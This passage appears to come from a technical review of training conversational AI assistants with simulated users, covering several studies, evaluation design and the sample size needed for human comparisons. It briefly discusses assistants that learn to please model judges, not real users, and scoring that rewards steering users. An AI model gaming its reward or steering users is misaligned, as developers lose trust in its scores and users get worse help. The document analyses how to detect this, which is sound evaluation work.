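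None of the six methods involved clarifying questions. Questions also let users decide what to reveal, so people would probably accept them more readily than silent inference, but the study didn't test this. Questions can interrupt someone repeatedly, though, while written instructions take effort only once. These scores are themselves survey answers, and three of the six methods were hypothetical, so different descriptions might have produced different scores.

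### Designing for people who are still deciding

An assistant should let users say "I don't know". Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that a cook wants adventurous food, and it assumes that her answers are right 90% of the time. If she has no view and picks an answer at random, the assistant becomes 90% confident of a preference she doesn't have. Allowing "I don't know" avoids this, though the assistant still has to find out what she means by it. If she doesn't care, it can choose for her. If she is torn between two things she values, it should explain what she would give up with each choice. If she has never thought about it, an example may help.

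Examples remind people of things they would otherwise forget, as the test articles did for participants in Li and colleagues' study. But people can also start from a single example and adjust too little, as they did with the prize in the betting experiment. Two or three contrasting examples are safer, such as a mild dish, a hot one and one with an unfamiliar ingredient, and the assistant should vary their order.

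Users also need a way to revise what the assistant has recorded. In PRISM-X, almost everyone endorsed their old statement, yet nearly half changed it when they had the chance. Asking "Is this still right?" may therefore miss changes that users would make if they could edit a list of their preferences. The list should allow exceptions, because someone who wants quick recipes on weekdays may enjoy spending all Sunday on a stew.

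Finally, developers can train assistants with personas whose wishes are incomplete or can change. Dai and colleagues' model of conversation already allows for a user whose intent starts vague and becomes clearer, although it assumes a fixed underlying need. A persona could similarly contain reasons instead of a finished list of preferences, such as wanting to eat less meat for the climate, having two hungry teenagers and being short of money. The simulated user wouldn't decide whether she wants lentil lasagne until the assistant suggests it. The persona could also include facts that would change her mind, so that she likes the idea of slow-cooked lamb until she hears how long it takes.

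Scoring these conversations is harder, because a score based on what the simulated user wants at the end would again reward steering. A developer could instead score the answer against the persona's reasons and the relevant facts, which don't change during the conversation. The developer could also run each conversation twice with the options in a different order, and lower the score if the user ends up with a different dish. GPT-4o favoured the first option far more than PRISM-X participants did, so the developer would need to calibrate this check against real people. Otherwise the assistant might learn to correct for a bias that its real users hardly have.

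## Whether the training helps real users, and what improves it

The faults of simulated users matter only if they make the trained assistant worse for real people, and the evidence on this is mixed. In one controlled test, training with an ordinary role-playing simulator brought no benefit that real users noticed. Two other projects that trained on simulated users report gains with real users.

### The same assistant, different practice partners

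Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant, a Qwen model with three billion parameters, each with a different simulated user. In the main experiment, they built all the simulated users on the same 14-billion-parameter model. One was a role-playing simulator, whose prompt gave it a goal and told it to act as a human who makes little effort and occasional mistakes. They fine-tuned another on about 269,000 real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, to write the user's messages.

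Each practice conversation lasted up to five turns. Two model judges then read the conversation and a summary of the user's goal, which the assistant never saw, and rated the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. Reinforcement learning made the replies in higher-scoring conversations more likely. Each copy had roughly 100,000 practice conversations, which took about three days on eight graphics processors.

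The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person picked a topic and answered a few questions about it to get some idea of what they wanted. They then worked with two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns. At each turn they chose the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply.

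| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator vs. role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

After the assistant trained on 100,000 conversations with the role-playing simulator, people liked it about as much as before. A study of this size can't rule out a small loss or a small gain, since the interval extends to almost 55%. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a real but modest improvement, and the untrained assistant still won about four in ten comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

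In their explanations, participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and aware of the context, though some found its responses too long or too literary. They liked the polish of the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator but called it stiff and complained about its bullet points.

The role-playing simulator wrote its own opening message, while every conversation with the fine-tuned simulator began with one written by a real user. The 57.3% therefore combines the effects of real openings and more realistic replies, which the study with people can't separate.

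### Why high scores in training mislead

The average training score of the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. To find out how much of such a gain depended on the simulator used in training, Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with simulated users it had not trained with. The table shows some of the results, including those for an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator that was given real opening messages and varied personas.

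| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-playing | Trained with role-playing, real openings and personas | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, real openings and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

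Some simulated users are easier to please than others, so the scores are best compared within a row. With the ordinary role-playing simulator, all three trained assistants look equally good. With the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scores almost ten points lower than the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. The last row uses a simulator that none of the assistants had trained with, which the researchers fine-tuned on later conversations, mostly with newer OpenAI models. The order of the assistants stayed the same.

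A role-playing simulator replies in predictable ways, so the assistant learns what works in a narrow range of conversations. It gets little practice with users who are curt, change direction or phrase things badly, and its weaker replies to them lead to conversations that are even less familiar. The results fit this explanation. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the gap between an assistant trained with it and one trained with role-play and real openings grew as conversations got longer. The gap stayed about the same when a role-playing simulator played the user.

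Testing with an unfamiliar simulator is a better check, but it can still overstate the benefit to real users. The assistant trained with ordinary role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one when tested with the fine-tuned simulator, but people saw no difference between the two. The scores in this table are the same kind of judge ratings that the assistants were trained to increase, so part of the gain may come from learning what the judges rate highly.

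### Real openings, personas and bigger simulators

The researchers therefore also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real WildChat users, with three model judges that played no part in training. Each request comes with a checklist of about 11 things a good reply should do, and the assistant whose reply does more of them wins.

| Simulated user in training | Win rate over the untrained assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
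|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-playing, with real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-playing, with real openings and personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned, with real openings | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Real opening messages are easy to add, and the assistant that practised with them beat the one trained with ordinary role-play 55.2% of the time. Adding personas made little further difference. The version with personas won 51.0% of the time against the version with only real openings, which is within the margin of error. These personas described behaviour, such as impatience, careless typing or wandering off the subject. They didn't include hidden preferences like a vegetarian diet, so the result doesn't show that personas with hidden preferences are useless for training a Questioner.

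The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still won 60.0% of comparisons against one trained on role-play with real openings. WildBench probably favours the fine-tuned simulator somewhat, because it comes from the same collection as the simulator's training data, though from conversations left out of the collection's release. The advantage over ordinary role-play was largest in creative writing, where the assistant satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist, with no clear difference in mathematics or coding. Practice with more realistic users seems to improve how an assistant deals with people more than how well it solves problems.

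A more capable role-player was no more useful. When Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the persona version with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the trained assistant's win rates over the untrained one were 60.0% and 63.3%, compared with 61.3% before. Win rates did rise with the size of the fine-tuned simulator, from 67.9% at 7 billion parameters to 68.4% at 14 billion and 75.0% at 32 billion. Almost all of that gain came from the largest model, so one more size would be needed to tell whether it is a trend. The researchers suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model captures more of how people write.

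They also trained an assistant without a simulated user, by having it write a single reply at some point in a real conversation and having the judges score that reply. On WildBench, this assistant beat the untrained one 67.9% of the time and was level with the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator (49.3%). Much of the benefit may therefore come from practising on real users' messages, whether or not a simulator continues the conversation. However, WildBench suits this method because it also tests one reply in a fixed conversation. In full conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. Training on single replies is also a poor way to teach a model to ask questions, because the judge scores each question without the conversation that would follow it.

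### Invented preferences that carried over to people

Invented users can also be used for training without simulating conversations. In *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization), Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to personalise its answers after seeing a few of a user's choices between other answers. In training, the model sees some of one invented user's choices, then learns to assign a higher probability to the answer that user would prefer for another question. Repeating this over many invented users teaches the model to infer a new user's preferences from a few comparisons.

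The researchers invented 1,500 people, or personas, for questions such as what to do at the weekend or which podcast to try. To make the answers differ in ways that matter to people, they had a model list several viewpoints before writing them. Answers to a question about learning to cook, for example, might focus on online videos, cookbooks or classes. If a persona had too little information to decide between two answers, GPT-4o could pick one at random and add a fact to the persona to justify the choice. Without these added facts, the same persona might prefer vegan cakes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. Adding them cut the uncertainty in a persona's choices from about 0.92 bits to 0.19. Because the choices were random, this step also made the personas somewhat less likely to follow stereotypes.

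For invented users who weren't in the training data, a model judge that read the persona preferred FSPO's answers to the ordinary Llama model's 82.6% of the time. In another version, the model first wrote a description of the user based on her choices, then used it to answer. This raised the win rate to 90.3%, close to the 90.9% that the ordinary model reached when given the true persona.

Singh and colleagues then tested FSPO with 50 real people. Each made nine choices to show their taste, then compared FSPO's answers to 11 new questions with another model's. FSPO won 68.2% of its comparisons with the ordinary model and 72.3% with a model fine-tuned by imitation on the same data. The researchers kept the answers to about the same length, in plain paragraphs and with the same number of viewpoints, so these features can't explain the preference.

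The lead over an even split fell from 32.6 points with invented users to 18.2 with real ones, a little over half as much. Some drop is unsurprising, because the invented users' choices followed from written descriptions and a similar process had produced the training data. A real person's nine choices can be inconsistent and leave out most of their tastes.

It is less certain how much of the 18 points comes from personalisation. With invented users, a model trained on everyone's pooled choices beat the ordinary model 72.4% of the time, even though it gave everybody the same answer. The people in the study didn't compare FSPO with this pooled model, so they may have been choosing answers that were better for anyone. In PRISM-X, an individually adapted model was only slightly more popular than one trained on pooled ratings.

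Still, this is good evidence that what a model learns from invented preferences can help real people. FSPO also avoids many problems with simulated conversation, because its invented users only choose between answers and never have to talk like humans.

### CollabLLM's gains with a role-playing simulator

CollabLLM is closer to the problem of asking questions. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to work with users on documents, code and mathematics. GPT-4o-mini played the user from a prompt, with a goal such as producing a particular article. To score a possible message, the system let the conversation continue for a few simulated turns and then scored the result. If $t$ is the whole conversation and $g$ the user's goal, the reward is approximately

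$$R(t,g) = S(t,g) - \min\big(\lambda N(t),\,1\big) + J(t)$$

Here $S$ measures how well the final document or solution matches a reference, $N$ counts the tokens in the conversation, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length, and $J$ is a model judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation was. The researchers averaged the total reward over several possible continuations of the conversation, so a question can earn credit for the better answer it leads to, as in Zhang, Knox and Choi's method.

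The training made the model ask for clarification more often. On a set of questions about short texts, which it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model and 15% for GPT-4o. But it also did so on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 4% for GPT-4o.

In the study with people, 201 participants wrote the same three kinds of text that Suh and colleagues later used. Each participant had at least eight turns with one of three assistants, without knowing which one. The assistants were the original Llama model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and CollabLLM. Participants rated the finished document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

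CollabLLM's documents got a rating of 9 or 10 from 56.9% of its users, compared with 39.3% for the original model. The paper's headline 17.6% increase in user satisfaction matches the difference between these shares. With about 60 people per assistant, the margin of error on that difference is about 18 points, so it could just about be due to chance. But CollabLLM also did better than the original model on the other measures. Its users spent 10.4% less time, and 63.8% of them found it highly engaging, compared with 42.6%.

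The comparison with the prompted model is more relevant to training because it shows what a developer could achieve with instructions alone. CollabLLM's users finished 15.6% faster than the prompted model's and gave higher average ratings during the conversation. One participant complained that the prompted model asked "the same questions over and over". Another praised CollabLLM for "asking questions and making you think of things you never thought of". But one user said CollabLLM, too, had asked for information they had already given.

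### Why the studies disagree

Suh and colleagues took the prompt for their ordinary role-playing simulator from CollabLLM and adapted their judges' instructions from the same paper. One team nevertheless reports a gain with people and the other found none. Several differences could explain this:

- The rewards were different. CollabLLM earned points for matching a reference document, keeping the conversation short and engaging the user. Suh's assistants earned a general rating for helpfulness, which a more polished reply might raise without serving the user better.
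- CollabLLM practised on document writing, the same kind of work that its human testers did. Suh's assistants practised on whatever WildChat users had asked about.
- CollabLLM started from a model with eight billion parameters instead of three, and a different model played the user.
- CollabLLM's participants rated finished documents and whole conversations. Suh's chose between two replies at every turn.

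Suh and colleagues' study could undervalue an assistant that asks good questions. People chose between single replies, which puts a question at a disadvantage, as it does in preference training. The conversation then continued from the chosen reply, so a question that lost to a finished draft never got an answer. The study does work well for its intended purpose, which was to compare simulated users across ordinary conversation.

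The reward and the judging method seem the most likely explanations, but the results differ in too many ways to confirm this. FSPO adds little to the comparison because its users made choices instead of holding conversations. Its success is compatible with Suh's negative result because a simulator can produce plausible preferences and still be a poor conversation partner.

These studies don't settle whether training a Questioner like STaR-GATE's helps real users. CollabLLM's reward covered other skills besides asking, so its results can't show how much the questions contributed. STaR-GATE's win rates were lower when other models played the user, which suggests its gains may also be smaller with real people, but those users were simulated too. A direct test would train identical Questioners, one with a role-playing simulator and one with a fine-tuned simulator, then let real people talk to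 each and compare the final answers.

### Realistic behaviour or known preferences

Fine-tuned simulators would complicate such a test. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) describe how they built one, UserLM-8b. They had GPT-4o summarise what the user wanted in each of 384,336 WildChat conversations, most of which were used for training. They then trained a base model, one without assistant training, to predict each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far. The model also learned when to end the conversation. Suh's fine-tuned simulator was trained the same way.

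To measure how well a simulator had learned to write like users, they used perplexity. If the model assigns probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$ to the $N$ tokens that real users wrote, the perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Big)$$

UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 on conversations from the original PRISM project, which weren't in its training data. This means its predictions were about as uncertain, on average, as a choice among seven equally likely next tokens. The best ordinary assistant model in the comparison had a perplexity of 20.8. UserLM's opening messages were also about as varied in wording as real users' and much more varied than GPT-4o's.

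GPT-4o's success as an assistant on coding and mathematics problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when UserLM, rather than GPT-4o, played the user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure a more realistic estimate. The drop alone doesn't prove that, because a simulator that garbled the problem would also make the assistant fail.

The researchers gave the simulator short summaries of what the user wanted, without the details. They couldn't direct it towards a task without a summary, and when they gave it a complete account, the simulator just repeated it. For the vegetarian, a summary might be that the user wants a pasta recipe. If a Questioner then asks what she doesn't eat, the simulator may invent a realistic reply, such as "no mushrooms pls".

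Training can still reward a recipe without mushrooms after that reply. The problem arises when the Questioner doesn't ask. A judge can mark down an assistant that guessed lasagne if the persona already includes a vegetarian diet, but not if the diet appears only once someone asks about it. Simulators that role-play personas have known preferences but behave unlike people, while fine-tuned simulators behave more like people but have no verified preferences.

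Developers could combine the two by fine-tuning a simulator on conversations with people whose preferences they know. They might pay people to complete a questionnaire, hold several conversations with an assistant and then correct their questionnaire answers. The simulator would learn how people with those preferences reveal them and what they forget to mention. Collecting this data would cost much more than downloading WildChat, but developers could use it for many training runs.

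Other remedies address parts of the problem. According to Suh and colleagues, HumanLM trains the simulator to reason before it writes the user's message. Its uneven results in the earlier comparisons suggest it isn't a general solution. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward the simulator for staying consistent with its persona. This should reduce contradictions, but it wouldn't settle which job Zara is applying for, because her persona doesn't mention one. FSPO's method of adding missing facts to the persona would settle that. Rewarding consistency too strongly could also lead the simulator to repeat the persona's wording, which GPT-4o already did far more than people did.

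Training with several simulated users can also help if they behave differently from one another, but a mixture that is more realistic on average isn't necessarily better for training. Suh and colleagues compared their simulators with real users on nine measures. Similarity on some of them, such as message length, message meaning and when the user stops, roughly tracked the quality of the resulting assistant. Similarity in average word length and capitalisation didn't, so making a simulator type in lower case may make it look more human without improving the training.

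### Checking a trained Questioner

A developer can catch many of these problems before releasing a model by changing one part of the test at a time:

1. Test the Questioner on new personas, preferably from a different source. If its score falls, it has probably learned the habits or tastes of the training personas.
2. Let a simulator that took no part in training play the user. At least one should be a fine-tuned simulator, since another role-playing model may behave much like the old one.
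3. Score the final answers with a different model judge, and read some of the conversations. If the original judge sees a large gain and the new one doesn't, the model has probably learned to please its judge.
4. Ask real people to compare the Questioner with the untrained model without knowing which is which. The untrained model should have a prompt that tells it to ask questions, so that the comparison shows what the training added.

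In the human comparison, people should bring their own requests and finish both conversations before choosing between the answers. Half the participants should start with each assistant, because answering the first assistant's questions can help someone work out what she wants and so make the second assistant's task easier. The developer should also record how long people spend and whether they give up, because a slightly better answer may not be worth the time spent on six questions.

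The study has to be large enough to detect a realistic improvement. If people compare 100 pairs of answers and choose the Questioner's 58 times, the margin of error is about 10 points. The true win rate could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, so the result is compatible with no improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 58%, using the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

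$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.58\times0.42}}{0.58-0.50}\right)^2 \approx 304$$

comparisons. Smaller effects require far more. A true win rate of 55% needs about 780, and 51% needs about 19,600, so no affordable study can show that training made no difference whatever.

The formula assumes that comparisons are independent. Five choices by one person give less information than five by different people, because someone who likes short answers will probably like them every time. If each person makes $m$ choices and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the number of choices must be multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho$. With five choices each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the study needs about 547 choices from 110 people. Ties, counted as half a win, reduce the requirement a little because they make the results less variable.

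For a Questioner, it is simpler to have each person choose once between two finished answers, which would take about 304 people. Suh and colleagues paid each participant \$10 for an estimated 40 minutes. At that rate, paying 304 people would cost about \$3,040, or roughly 1% of what the image assistant's 150,000 practice conversations would have cost with real people.
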